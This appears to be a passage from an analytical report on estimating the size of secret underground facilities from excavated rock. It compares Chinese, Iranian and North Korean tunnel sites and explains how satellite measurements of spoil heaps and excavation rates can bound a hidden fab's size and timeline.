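China has dug at least one secret industrial site larger than the reference fab. Project 816 is an unfinished plutonium plant inside a mountain at Fuling, in Chongqing, which China abandoned in 1984 and later opened to tourists. The most detailed Chinese account comes from two Chongqing Television reports of April 2010, which the US government's Open Source Center translated in *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010). The broadcaster put the volume of rock removed at 1.51 million m³, or 2.2 times that of the reference fab. Engineering records normally measure rock in place, but if this figure was for loose spoil, the space would be about 1 million m³, still 1.4 times the fab's volume.

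The complex has 18 artificial caves and more than 130 roads, tunnels and passages with a total length of 21 km. One entrance is nearly 7 m wide and 12 to 13 m high. If all 21 km were that large, the tunnels would take up about 1.8 million m³, more than the reported total, so most of them must be smaller. If their average cross-section were 30 to 50 m², they would take up 0.63 to 1.05 million m³, leaving 0.46 to 0.88 million m³ for the caves.

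On this estimate, the caves together have about the same volume as the reference fab's four halls, which total 0.56 million m³ including their roof arches. The average cave would be much smaller than a single fab hall, at 26,000 to 49,000 m³ compared with 140,000 m³. Some caves are certainly much larger than the average, and the biggest could be nearly as large as a fab hall, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

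The tallest space is 79.6 m high. The Chongqing reports describe nine storeys, and a manager at the company that runs the site told the broadcaster that each floor is about 5 m high. Nine floors would reach only 45 m, so the 79.6 m figure probably includes a tall reactor hall or the pits below it. The South China Morning Post's *From top secret bunker to tourist attraction* gives the same height and calls the cave the world's largest, but the powerhouse at Baihetan (89 m) and the Hyper-Kamiokande cavern (94 m) are now taller.

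The Chongqing reports do not give the width of any hall, but the reactor pit is 20 m in diameter, so the hall around it must be wider. The manager described a hall for three generators as half the size of a football pitch, or about 3,600 m², compared with 5,750 m² for one of the reference fab's halls. Project 816 therefore shows that China could secretly dig spaces of roughly the right kind within one mountain half a century ago. It does not show that China could dig four wide halls side by side.

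### Missile tunnels at Jilantai

The Chinese military's newer tunnels can be much smaller. The force that operates China's land-based missiles has a large training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*, by the Federation of American Scientists, identifies two drive-through tunnels there on satellite images. Each is about 350 m long, with entrances about 6 m wide and 6 m high. Most of each tunnel is 13 m wide, widening to 20 m for a 75 m section at one end. Their purpose is uncertain, but they may hide mobile missile launchers or protect them during reloading.

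Each tunnel has a floor area of 275 m × 13 m plus 75 m × 20 m, or about 5,100 m². This is larger than the floor area of Fordow's centrifuge hall and slightly smaller than that of one of the reference fab's halls. Assuming an average height of 8 m, each tunnel would have a volume of about 41,000 m³, and the two together would have about 12% of the reference fab's volume. This share would be 9% if the average height were 6 m and 15% if it were 10 m.

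These tunnels may not be comparable with a rock cavern. An observer can measure a tunnel's inside width from orbit only if the structure was once open to the sky, which suggests that the builders dug a trench, roofed it and buried it. A trench does not need a self-supporting rock roof, so a width of 20 m is much easier to achieve there than inside a mountain.

### The "Underground Great Wall"

The largest figure by far is for the network of tunnels in which China hides and moves its nuclear missiles. In December 2009, a Chinese military newspaper, *China Defense Daily*, described part of the network in the mountains of Hebei province, and Chinese media called it the "Underground Great Wall". The reports put its length at more than 5,000 km, according to *China's "Underground Great Wall" and Nuclear Deterrence* (Hsiao, 2009). In 1995, the *Liberation Army Daily* had already reported on a "Great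 Wall" project that tens of thousands of army engineers had completed after ten years of work.

These accounts don't independently confirm the length or layout, and they give no cross-section. A missile launcher could pass through a tunnel 6 m wide and 6 m high, the size of the Jilantai entrances. With that 36 m² cross-section, 5,000 km of tunnel would have a volume of 180 million m³, about 260 times that of the reference fab and 120 times that of Project 816. If many passages fit only people and cables, and the average cross-section is 10 m², the total would still be 50 million m³, about 70 times the volume of the reference fab.

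There are good reasons to doubt the reported length. Digging 180 million m³ in ten years would mean removing enough rock for 26 reference fabs every year. A military that wants to deter an attack also has a motive to exaggerate how well it has protected its missiles. But even if China had dug only 1% of the reported length, it would have moved more than twice as much rock as the reference fab requires. The fab's volume equals 19 km of tunnel at 36 m², or 0.4% of the reported length.

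### The argument over what the tunnels hold

The reported length led to a dispute about whether the size of an excavation reveals its contents. Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, studied the network and suggested that it could hold up to 3,000 nuclear weapons. At the time, American intelligence agencies estimated that China had about 300. Karber reasonably asked why a country with so few warheads would build so many tunnels.

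*The "Underground Great Wall"* (Acton 2011), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, argues that a country might build underground bases because it has few warheads, since a small force needs many hiding places to survive a surprise attack. Acton compares this to an American plan of the late 1970s to build 4,600 silos for 200 missiles and move the missiles between them, so that the Soviet Union would have had to target every silo. Assuming one missile per silo would have overestimated the force by a factor of 23. The United States never built the system, so the example shows only that planners found the logic persuasive.

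Acton also objected to how the higher warhead estimates were made. One method took a 1960s American forecast of China's 1973 warhead count and assumed that production had continued at a constant rate since. Zhang (2012), in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, made a similar criticism and argued from data on nuclear material that China had a few hundred weapons.

In a separate piece, the Belfer Center's *China's Underground Great Wall*, Zhang argued that the tunnels are mainly a launch base, where crews can move missiles by rail and truck and prepare them out of sight. Zhang compared the tunnels to the ocean around a missile submarine, which has to be vast even though the submarine carries only about a hundred warheads. Zhang conceded that Karber's reasoning might hold if the tunnels were only warehouses, since a state would not keep adding storage space it did not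 need.

Acton and Zhang have the stronger argument, as the Jilantai tunnels illustrate. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that one of those 350 m tunnels could hypothetically hold a dozen launchers, though it expects fewer in practice. At that density, 5,000 km of tunnel would hold about 170,000 launchers. Nobody thinks China has anything close to that number, so tunnel length doesn't usefully limit estimates of the arsenal's size. The length is not evidence that the arsenal is small either, and Zhang's estimate of a few hundred depends on separate evidence about nuclear material.

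The same caution applies to a suspected fab. If a state has removed 0.7 million m³ of rock from a mountain, the volume is sufficient for the reference fab, but the rock could equally have come from 19 km of missile tunnel. The South Korean reports on Kumchang-ri contained a version of this mistake, because they based the size of reactor the site could hold on the volume of the excavation.

### Why wide halls are rarer than long tunnels

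Floor area can be as misleading as volume. A tunnel 6 m wide and 19 km long has 114,000 m² of floor, about five times as much as the reference cleanroom, but no part of it could hold the four stacked levels of a conventional fab. Excavating a metre of fab hall removes about 610 m³ of rock, including the roof arch, compared with 36 m³ for a metre of tunnel. The fab needs 920 m of hall this size at one site.

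No military site described here has published dimensions that match those of a fab hall. The centrifuge hall at Fordow is about half as wide. The Jilantai tunnels are 20 m wide for only 75 m of their length and may be covered trenches. Project 816 has at least one hall more than 20 m wide, but its caves are probably much smaller on average than a fab hall. The North Korean air bases could be an exception if Bogle's floor areas are right, though the aircraft inside them do not need the width those areas imply.

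States that dig long, narrow tunnels may also be able to dig wide halls. Missiles, fighters and centrifuges all fit in narrow spaces, which are cheaper to support and safer under attack, so military planners seldom have a reason to go wider. Civil engineers do need wide halls, for example for underground power stations. The powerhouse hall at Baihetan alone is nearly twice the size of the whole reference fab, and a Chinese fab builder could draw on the firms that dug it. A country without large underground power stations or similar works would have less experience, and the abandoned tunnel near Hamhung may be an example of what can go wrong.

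The sample is also biased, because it includes only sites that governments announced or opened to visitors, that spies exposed, or that analysts found in satellite images. A state may have wide military halls that outsiders have not identified. Judging by the known sites, a total of 0.7 million m³ would be unremarkable for a country with a large tunnelling programme, but several parallel halls 25 m wide under one mountain would be unusual for a military site.

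The table includes the Baihetan hall as a civil comparison.

| Site | Floor area | Widest hall | In-place volume | Ratio to reference fab | How well the figures are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fab | 23,000 m² of cleanroom | 25 m | 0.7 million m³ | 1 | Calculated for a notional plant |
| Fordow | 3,250 m² in the centrifuge hall | 13 m | About 0.09 million m³ (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.24) | Hall length and width from Iran's plan; height, second hall and tunnels assumed |
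| Kumchang-ri | Unknown | Unknown | 0.27 to 0.4 million m³ | 0.4 to 0.6 | Unconfirmed South Korean reports; may count loose spoil |
| Sonjesan | Perhaps 17,000 m² | Unknown | At least 0.07 million m³ | At least 0.1 | One analyst's measurement of the spoil heaps; tunnel height assumed |
| Project 816 | About 3,600 m² in the generator hall | More than 20 m | 1.51 million m³ (1 million if loose spoil) | 2.2 (1.4 if loose spoil) | Chinese television; total plausible, hall widths inferred |
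| Jilantai, each of two tunnels | 5,100 m² | 20 m, for 75 m | About 0.04 million m³ | 0.06 | Length and width from satellite images; height assumed |
| "Underground Great Wall" | About 30 million m² | Unknown | About 180 million m³ | About 260 | Length from Chinese media, unconfirmed; cross-section assumed |
| Baihetan, one powerhouse hall | About 15,000 m² | 34 m | 1.3 million m³ | 1.9 | Published dimensions of a civil project |

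## Where the spoil goes and how it is measured

At a swell factor of 1.5, the reference fab's 0.7 million m³ of rock becomes about 1.05 million m³ of loose spoil. Granite weighs 2.6 to 2.8 tonnes per cubic metre in place, so the spoil would weigh 1.8 to 2.0 million tonnes. Heaped 10 m high, it would cover about 11 hectares, allowing for the sloping sides that broken rock forms when tipped. That is at least 25 times the area of the largest heap at Punggye-ri, North Korea's nuclear test site.

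The swell factor of 1.5 is at the low end of published values. Engineering ToolBox's *Soil and Rock*, a reference table for engineers, lists a swell of 75 to 80% for granite and gneiss, or a factor of up to 1.8. Spike VM's *Bulking swell factors* gives 72% for granite and 63% for limestone, citing Alaska's transport department. ProjectEngineer's *Swell factors for various soils* lists 65% for well-blasted rock and 54% for sandstone. Loadscan, which sells equipment for measuring truckloads, uses a factor of 1.5 for blasted rock in a truck and 1.3 once machines have compacted it. The fab's spoil would weigh the same whatever the factor, but its volume would be 0.91 million m³ at 1.3 and 1.26 million m³ at 1.8.

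Trucks carrying 15 m³ each would need 70,000 trips to remove 1.05 million m³, or about 78 a day over 900 working days. Each load would weigh about 26 tonnes, which suits a mid-sized off-road dump truck but exceeds the legal limit for many road trucks. Loads of 20 tonnes would require about 100 trips a day, and loads of 40 tonnes about 50.

This traffic would be less conspicuous from orbit than would be expected from the totals. If crews worked around the clock and each round trip took half an hour, a satellite image would show only one or two trucks on the road. A busy quarry produces similar traffic. The heap is better evidence because it remains from one satellite pass to the next.

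### How an analyst measures a pile

An analyst first traces the outline of the spoil on an optical image with pixels smaller than a metre, where fresh rock usually stands out from soil and plants. The analyst can then calculate the area from the outline, but the height is harder to measure.

The height of a pile's edge can be estimated quickly by multiplying the length of its shadow by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A 10 m heap, for example, casts a 17 m shadow when the sun is at 30°. This method works only on level ground, and tunnel spoil in mountains is seldom on level ground. If the ground falls away at 10°, the same heap casts a shadow about 25 m long, and an analyst who assumed flat ground would calculate a height of more than 14 m. Shadows also give the height only at the edge of the pile.

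Stereo images are more reliable. A satellite photographs the site from two angles, and software matches the same points in both pictures. High points shift more between the pictures than low ones, so the software can calculate a height for every cell of a grid, producing a digital surface model. Subtracting a model made before the digging from a later one gives each cell's change in height. The volume of the pile is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the cell's area.

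Marí, de Franchis and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Stockpile Volume Monitoring using Multi-view Stereo from SkySat Imagery*, tested a version of this on coal heaps at the Richards Bay export terminal in South Africa. They used images from small commercial satellites, with pixels of about 0.7 m, taken on 43 dates between January and July 2020. Errors in the recorded camera angles made height models from different image pairs disagree by a few metres. Correcting the angles reduced the disagreement to tens of centimetres.

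The team then compared its volumes with the coal weights that staff had recorded on site. The two usually agreed to within 0.3 million tonnes, or roughly 0.3 million m³ of coal. That would be a large error for a fab's spoil heap, but over the 1.6 km² storage yard it is an average height error of only about 20 cm. Some of the difference was probably real change in the stock between the weighings and the images, since ships and trains can alter it within hours. A spoil heap covers a much smaller area and changes more slowly.

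Radar satellites can also map heights. *New TanDEM-X global dataset* (2023), from the German space agency DLR, describes maps made with a pair of these satellites that show how the Earth's surface changed over six to eight years. Analysts can use them to work out how much rock and soil a surface coal mine has moved. The specification in DLR's *TanDEM-X* brochure allows a height error between points of 2 m on gentle ground and 4 m on slopes steeper than 20%. Maps made so many years apart cannot track a dig month by month, but they can supply the "before" model for a mountain with no earlier stereo images.

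### How large the errors are

Studies of quarries and mines report volume errors of less than 2%, even where individual heights are wrong by 1 or 2 m. The volume errors can be this small because many of the height errors are random and largely cancel out over thousands of cells.

- At a Korean quarry, *Accuracy assessment of topographic volume estimation using Kompsat-3 and 3-A stereo data* (2017) found height errors of about 1 m and a volume error below 1% compared with a drone survey. A second satellite did worse because its two images differed too much in viewing geometry.
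- For coal mines in northern China, *Volume Estimation of Land Surface Change Based on GaoFen-7* (2025) reports an average height error of 1.99 m and a volume error of 0.26%. The volume figure is probably flattering. The mine's own reports covered different dates, so the researchers assumed a constant monthly output to make them match.
- Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Calculation of Excavation Volume in Open-Pit Mines Under Complex Conditions*, studied three pits in Inner Mongolia over 12 years and found errors of 0.5 to 1.7% compared with measured volumes. They give the typical height error as 1.67 m in one place and 2.39 m in another.

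The smallest of the Inner Mongolian pits covers 11 hectares, about the same area as the reference fab's heap. The error there was 67,000 m³ on an excavation of about 4 million m³. The same error on a heap of 1.05 million m³ would be 6%, which is a better guide to the error an analyst could expect than the percentages from huge mines.

Low sun can cause much larger local errors. Yao and colleagues found a steep-sided hollow that appeared in the models from May 2014 and August 2015 but not in the one from January 2015, when long winter shadows hid the bottom from the matching software. Drone images from late 2024 showed another hollow that a satellite model from about the same time missed. Similarly, if the "before" model of a mountain ravine dates from winter, the ravine may look full before any rock is dumped in it, and the later fill will seem smaller than it is.

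The volume estimate also depends on which dates are compared. In a pit where crews repeatedly dug and refilled, Yao and colleagues got 6.5 million m³, about a third of the measured volume, by comparing only the first and last models. Adding up the changes between successive models reduced the error to 1.4%. But in a pit where crews only dug, the same method overstated the volume by 55% because each comparison added its own errors. For a spoil heap, comparing only the first and last images similarly misses rock that crews dumped and later removed, while adding up a long series of comparisons can count noise as rock.

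### From the pile back to the cavern

Suppose an analyst measures a heap that covers 105,000 m² and averages 10 m in height, for a volume of 1.05 million m³. Random height errors mostly cancel, but an error that raises or lowers the whole surface does not. With good stereo images from before the dig, 0.5 m is a cautious allowance for this shared error, and it changes the volume by 5%. Without them, the analyst has to infer the shape of the ground under the heap from its surroundings, and a plausible error of 2 m would change the volume by 20%.

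The analyst next divides by a swell factor, which might be 1.8 for fresh granite that trucks have just tipped and 1.3 for a heap that bulldozers have spread and packed. The table gives the space underground for each combination.

| Elevation data from before the dig | Loose volume | In place, swell 1.8 | In place, swell 1.5 | In place, swell 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good stereo images | 1.00 to 1.10 million m³ | 0.55 to 0.61 million m³ | 0.67 to 0.74 million m³ | 0.77 to 0.85 million m³ |
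| None, ground inferred | 0.84 to 1.26 million m³ | 0.47 to 0.70 million m³ | 0.56 to 0.84 million m³ | 0.65 to 0.97 million m³ |

Even with good images, the estimate could fall between 0.55 and 0.85 million m³. Most of that range comes from the swell factor, so knowing the rock type and how the crews handled the rock would help more than a better satellite. Geological maps can help identify the rock, and images of bulldozers working on the heap suggest a lower factor.

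At the reference fab's ratio of about 30 m³ of rock per square metre of cleanroom, the range corresponds to a cleanroom of 18,000 to 28,000 m². An analyst could therefore distinguish the spoil of a pilot line from that of a commercial fab, but not a 20,000 m² fab from a 25,000 m² one. This assumes that the heap contains all the rock excavated from underground and no other rock.

### Rock from roads and terraces

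Builders also cut rock and soil at the surface to make roads, level yards and entrances, and they may tip it onto the same heap. For example, a level yard 200 m long and 100 m from front to back, cut entirely into a 20° slope, produces about 360,000 m³ of material, measured in place. That is half as much as excavating the reference fab does.

Colour can help separate the two. 38 North's *New Tunneling Activity at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2013) identified a large new dump, seen in June 2013 near a tunnel entrance at Punggye-ri, as rock from inside the mountain because it was light grey and the dirt around it was brown. The test is weaker where the same kind of rock is exposed at the surface or where a road cut reaches fresh rock.

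A pile's position also helps show whether it came from tunnelling. At Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex that Iran is building 2 km south of its Natanz enrichment plant, Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Imagery Update*, distinguished the main spoil piles from a fast-growing one that they associated with road grading and site clearance. Counting both would have led them to conclude that tunnelling was speeding up, when they believed it was nearly finished. At North Korea's Sohae launch site, 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) describes workers chipping away at a large hillside near a tunnel entrance, and rock from a cut like that could easily be mistaken for tunnel spoil.

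A pair of surface models gives a more general solution, because surface digging lowers the ground and tunnelling does not. The analyst adds up the new fill on the map, divides it by the swell factor to get its in-place volume, and subtracts the volume of the surface cuts. The remainder must have come from underground. For a map with 1.05 million m³ of new fill and 100,000 m³ of surface cuts, a swell factor of 1.5 gives 0.6 million m³ of underground excavation. The method fails if material enters or leaves the mapped area, so a state hiding a fab would want to move material across the map's boundary.

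### Ways of getting rid of a million cubic metres

Dumping the rock just outside the portal takes the least work and leaves the clearest trace. At Punggye-ri, 38 North gauged the growth of one heap by comparing it with a small shack and a shallow pit nearby. In January 2017, fresh spoil lay on top of recent snow, which showed that crews were still digging. 38 North's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2018) reports about nine mining carts at another entrance, apparently new rails on top of the heap and a marked expansion along one side. In March 2022, according to 38 North's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022), traffic had worn through the snow on the roads to one entrance but not on the roads to the others, and a probable new spoil pile had formed opposite.

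Spoil is harder to outline when it is dumped in a valley. An older dump at Punggye-ri ran into a canyon, where spoil has no distinct edge and rock slides could look similar. But the fill still raises the valley floor. In a V-shaped valley with 30° sides, the reference fab's spoil would form a fill 30 m deep and nearly 700 m long. Stereo or radar height maps have errors far smaller than 30 m, so an analyst could measure the change with a reliable elevation model of the valley from before the dumping. The builders would also have to route any stream under or around the fill.

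A state could use the rock, as civil engineers routinely do. In the 1970s the U.S. Department of Transportation commissioned a report to help planners make better use of rock and earth from transport tunnels. North Korea did this on a small scale in May 2022, when crews at Punggye-ri spread grey tunnel spoil over the access roads, probably to repair them after winter. 38 North warned that this would make estimates of tunnel length less precise, because analysts had relied on the growth of the spoil heap.

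Roads would use only part of a fab's spoil. The spoil, packed down to 0.91 million m³, would cover about 180 km of road 10 m wide to a depth of half a metre. A railway embankment 5 m high and 12 m wide at the top would use it all in about 9 km. The fab's own concrete would use much less. Sand and crushed stone make up roughly 70% of concrete, so the 92,000 m³ in Intel's Fab 42 would take about 64,000 m³ of solid rock, or 9% of the rock from the reference fab. Making the sand and crushed stone also requires crushers and screens, which an analyst might spot near the portal.

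Thin layers are the hardest to measure. A half-metre layer of packed rock is thinner than the 1 to 2 m error in individual stereo heights, and Marí and colleagues discarded everything less than 3 m high at Richards Bay to remove noise. An analyst would have to find the layer by its colour, estimate its thickness and accept a large error. At half a metre thick, the fab's spoil would cover 1.8 km², so the change in colour might be easier to see than a heap, even if the volume were harder to calculate.

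Rivers can carry spoil away. In July 2013, a flood at Punggye-ri washed away most of the heap at one entrance, and anyone who first measured the heap afterwards would have badly underestimated the tunnel's size. A state that dumped its rock in a river would have to add about 2,000 tonnes a day for 900 days. Fine material would cloud the water, while larger blocks would settle near the dumping point and form bars. People in downstream towns or a neighbouring country might notice before a satellite analyst did. Dumping in deep water at sea would leave less visible evidence once the rock sank, but it requires a coast, a loading jetty and barges.

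Old quarries and mines could hold the spoil. Filling an open pit is measurable because it raises the pit floor. In one pit, Yao and colleagues observed about 40 m of backfill in the south while digging continued in the north. An abandoned underground mine would hide the spoil much better, since filling it doesn't change the surface. But it would need more than 0.9 million m³ of accessible space, and loaded trucks would have to keep driving in and leaving empty. A working mine could also provide a cover story, because mining normally produces waste rock.

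Rail can take the spoil out of the area. One train a day would be enough, with 34 wagons carrying 60 tonnes each. But a new spur would be visible. At Sohae, 38 North saw crews adding soil to a rail bed while the line was being built. A state could avoid this by choosing a mountain beside an existing railway and loading the wagons under a roof, but it would still need somewhere to put 1.8 million tonnes of rock at the other end.

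Conveyors can also carry spoil to a heap away from the portal. According to Tunnels and Tunnelling, a trade magazine, belts can move spoil continuously through a small space, and some now lift it vertically or up steep inclines. They handle large boulders poorly, so crews who blast the rock may have to crush it first. A belt in a side tunnel could bring the spoil out in the next valley, where an analyst might not connect it with the suspected site.

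A careful state would probably combine several of these routes. Each would then look smaller, but the state would have to hide more sites and keep more drivers and contractors quiet. An analyst who measures a single heap gets only a minimum estimate of the space underground, and the estimate rises as the analyst finds more disposal sites.

### Whether spoil can show how deep a tunnel goes

Analysts have also used spoil to estimate a facility's depth, which determines whether bombs can reach it. Iran announced the Pickaxe Mountain project in 2020 as a centrifuge assembly plant. In May 2023, *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the halls were probably 80 to 100 m underground. Analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, based this estimate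 on "the size of the spoil piles and other satellite data". They had identified three large mounds and four entrances, each about 6 m wide and 8 m high.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argues in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) that spoil piles give some idea of how much material crews have removed but not of the design inside, because a tunnel produces about the same volume of spoil whether it runs level, upward or downward.

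The geometry supports CSIS. A level entrance tunnel 6 m wide, 8 m high and 500 m long yields about 24,000 m³ of rock. Tunnels and Tunnelling gives 10% as a normal gradient for trucks and 20% as possible. At 10%, a downward tunnel covering the same horizontal distance would end 50 m lower and yield only about 120 m³ more rock. At 20%, it would end 100 m lower and yield less than 500 m³ more. No analyst could detect either difference in a spoil heap, even though 100 m is as large as the depth estimate itself.

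The total volume of spoil limits how much tunnel the crews could have dug, and therefore how deep they could have gone, but this limit is usually too high to be useful. If a heap represented 100,000 m³ of rock in place, all from tunnels of this size, the tunnels would be about 2 km long. That is enough to reach far more than 100 m below the surface in most mountains, or to form a shallow network with many branches.

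Terrain gives better evidence. At Punggye-ri, 38 North calculated the depth of past nuclear tests by subtracting the height of the tunnel entrance from the height of the ground above each test, assuming the tunnel was level. Seismologists had already located the explosions, so the analysts knew which point on the mountain to use. Nobody outside Iran has published a comparable location for the halls at Pickaxe Mountain. *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022) nonetheless concludes that they would be deeper than Fordow's, and bases its view of the possible floor space on the size of the mountain. The Jerusalem Post gives summit heights of 1,608 m for Pickaxe Mountain and about 960 m for the mountain over Fordow. Calculating the cover over the halls also requires the height of the entrances and the distance from them to the halls.

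CSIS describes the depth estimates as relying on spoil, but omits the "other satellite data" mentioned in the Associated Press account. If those data included terrain, 80 to 100 m could still be a sensible depth for level tunnels that reach a certain distance into the mountain. PBS's *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* repeats the estimate and adds that some experts think the site could be deeper. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the estimate, but the点 figure is a guess about terrain and layout, based very little on the spoil heaps.

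### Dating the digging

Spoil is more useful for judging when crews were digging. If the reference fab's crews removed their rock at an even rate over three years, a single heap would grow by about 29,000 m³ a month. Crews usually extend a heap by tipping rock over its edge. At that rate, a face 10 m high and 300 m long would advance by about 10 m a month, which is easy to see on an ordinary satellite photograph. If crews instead spread the rock over the whole heap, the surface would rise by less than 30 cm a month, which is too little to measure reliably from month to month.

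When the edge of a spoil heap stops moving, the digging has probably slowed. Albright and Burkhard used this reasoning in May 2022, when the main heaps at Pickaxe Mountain had hardly changed since the previous November and a probable concrete plant had appeared. They concluded that the excavation was largely complete and that the site might be ready for initial operation that year.

That forecast was wrong, although the slowdown may have been real. CSIS reports that excavation sped up between June and September 2025 and that construction was still under way in the summer of 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (2025) gives a different account of the same months. It describes building materials stored on part of the spoil pile and interprets them as a sign that crews were finishing the interior,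 with no major new digging. Crews are unlikely to store materials where they are about to tip rock, but the Institute's evidence covers only a small area of one heap. A heap may stop growing because crews have finished, paused or started taking the spoil elsewhere.

By July 2026, crews at Pickaxe Mountain were flattening the spoil heaps and removing some of the rock. Using radar and optical images, CSIS interpreted this as part of a shift from excavation to work inside. An analyst who began measuring then would underestimate the volume of spoil and would need older images to correct the figure. For a suspected fab, the best estimate may therefore come from the month when the heaps were largest, which the analyst may only recognise afterwards.

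An analyst with a good series of images can use the spoil to roughly estimate the minimum volume of the underground space and to see when digging sped up or slowed down. The spoil does not show the depth, layout or purpose of that space. A small heap is weak evidence that no fab exists unless the analyst has also searched nearby valleys, quarries, embankments and railway lines for more spoil.

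## How long the digging takes and whether its blasts can be detected

A spoil heap grows only as fast as crews can break rock and carry it out. Drill-and-blast crews work in repeated rounds, so the length of a round sets the pace of the job. For one of the reference fab's access tunnels, with a cross-section of 60 m² and an advance of 4 m per round, a plausible timetable is:

| Step | What the crew does | Hours |
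|---|---|---|
| Drilling | Marks out the face and drills about 100 holes, each 4 m deep | 4.5 |
| Charging | Loads the holes with explosive and connects the detonators | 2 |
| Blasting | Withdraws, fires the round and lets the fans clear the fumes | 0.5 |
| Clearing | Loads 240 m³ of rock, or 360 m³ once broken, into about 24 trucks | 2.5 |
| Scaling | Knocks down loose pieces | 0.5 |
| Support | Sprays concrete and installs rock bolts | 2 |

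These hours are estimates, and the last step can take far longer in weak rock. *Optimising Tunnel Blasting*, by Cardu and Todaro, similarly describes a cycle in which drilling, loading and preparing the round take up most of the time.

At 12 hours a round, a crew could advance 8 m a day, but crews seldom keep that up. *Safeguards Tools for Geological Repositories* (Finch, 2009) gives 2.5 to 5 m a day as typical for drill and blast, which is about one round. At Olkiluoto, where Finland is building a repository for spent nuclear fuel, crews drove a little over 5 km of access tunnel in six years, or about 2.3 m a day, but they also sank three shafts and stopped to drill pilot holes and survey the rock (Heikkinen, 2021, *Geophysical methods to detect tunnelling at a geological repository site*). At 2.5 to 5 m a day, a tunnel with a 60 m² cross-section yields 150 to 300 m³ of rock a day.

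### From one face to many

During the first months of the job, that is nearly all the rock the builders can remove. Until the access tunnel reaches the site of the halls, crews have only one face to blast, or two if they drive both of the reference fab's tunnels at once. At Hyper-Kamiokande, 18 months passed between the start of the access tunnel and the start of the dome. The Swedish builders now extending a repository for short-lived nuclear waste planned a similar interval. According to World Nuclear News' *Skanska contracted for Swedish repository expansion work*, blasting began in January 2025, and work on the new caverns was due to start in the third quarter of 2026.

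Building inside a mountain shortens this stage because the access tunnels can be level. Heikkinen calculates that trucks need at least 5 km of sloping tunnel to reach a depth of 430 m from flat ground, which takes more than three years to dig at 4 m a day. The reference fab's level tunnels have nearly as much rock above them after 600 m, which takes 150 days at the same rate.

Once cross-tunnels connect the four halls, crews can dig each hall from both ends, which gives them eight faces. A drilling rig can then move to a second face while loaders clear the first, which keeps both in use. Excavation speeds up more once the roof is secure and crews blast downward in benches. A bench blast 25 m wide, 4 m high and 10 m long breaks up 1,000 m³ of rock, four times as much as a tunnel round. By then, the number of trucks that can pass through the access tunnels may limit the pace.

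Tunnel boring machines, which grind out a round hole with a rotating head, do not help much with the halls. The machine in Finch's main example cut a tunnel 5.15 m in diameter. A fab hall has a cross-section of about 610 m², as much as 29 such tunnels, and crews would still have to break out the rock left between the round holes. They would also have to turn the machine round or take it apart every 230 m. Boring suits railway or water tunnels many kilometres long, which are long enough to make up for the time spent bringing in and assembling the machine.

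### What completed projects achieved

The best-documented excavation rates come from Hyper-Kamiokande, where crews averaged about 310 m³ per calendar day over the whole job. The University of Tokyo's *Excavation of the Colossal Cavern for Hyper-Kamiokande Completed* (2025) dates the start of the cylindrical part to October 2023, so the rates for the dome and cylinder can be estimated separately. If the dome is treated as a slice of a sphere, it holds about 44,000 m³, which crews removed at only 130 m³ a day. They dug the cylinder below it at about 410 m³ a day. The work finished six months late, after engineers found that the cavern walls needed more reinforcement.

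The caverns for the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE) in South Dakota look more like a fab. Asaoka and colleagues list two halls 19.8 m wide, 28 m high and 144.5 m long, plus a lower one for utilities. *LBNF/DUNE gears up for next stage of construction in South Dakota* (2023), from Fermilab, the American physics laboratory that runs the project, reports that crews had brought out about 550,000 tons of rock by July 2023. Fermilab puts the final total at close to 800,000 tons after almost two years of blasting. *Excavation of huge caverns complete for the US Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment* (Banks, 2024) reported the end of the digging on 2 February 2024. If these are American tons and the rock weighs 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, it filled about 270,000 m³ before it was dug out, and crews removed an average of about 380 m³ a day.

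DUNE's builders faced a difficulty that a fab in a hillside would not have. The halls lie a mile (1.6 km) down an old gold mine, so crews had to take their machines apart, lower them through a shaft and reassemble them at the bottom, and all the rock had to come up by shaft. Before any blasting, Fermilab had to renovate the shaft, update the rock crusher and build a conveyor three quarters of a mile long.

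| Project | Rock in place | Time spent digging | Average per calendar day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Kamiokande, whole site | 479,000 m³ | May 2021 to July 2025 | 310 m³ |
| Hyper-Kamiokande, dome only | About 44,000 m³ | November 2022 to October 2023 | 130 m³ |
| Hyper-Kamiokande, cylinder only | About 273,000 m³ | October 2023 to July 2025 | 410 m³ |
| DUNE | About 270,000 m³ | Almost two years, to early 2024 | 380 m³ |
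| Olkiluoto access tunnel | About 100,000 m³ | Six years from 2004 | 50 m³ |
| Project 816 | 1.51 million m³ | Some 17 years, to 1984 | 240 m³ |

Chinese hydropower halls would be a better guide to what a state with a large tunnelling industry can do, but their excavation rates are harder to establish. Asaoka and colleagues list the Baihetan powerhouse as starting operation in December 2022 but do not say when crews dug it. Excavating its 1.3 million m³ would have taken about nine years at 400 m³ a day, or three and a half at 1,000 m³ a day. The builders of a dam have strong reasons not to wait nine years for the powerhouse, so the higher rate seems more likely. Excavation dates are also missing for the gas storage caverns at Namikata in Japan, which are 26 m wide and 30 m high, almost the cross-section of a fab hall. They opened in March 2013 and hold about 300,000 m³ each.

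### Project 816 and the size of the workforce

China dug Project 816, its unfinished plutonium plant, with far more people and far less machinery. About 60,000 people worked on it over some 17 years, and 56 soldiers died. Excavation averaged 240 m³ a day over that period, but the digging itself was probably faster, because workers spent part of those years installing equipment.

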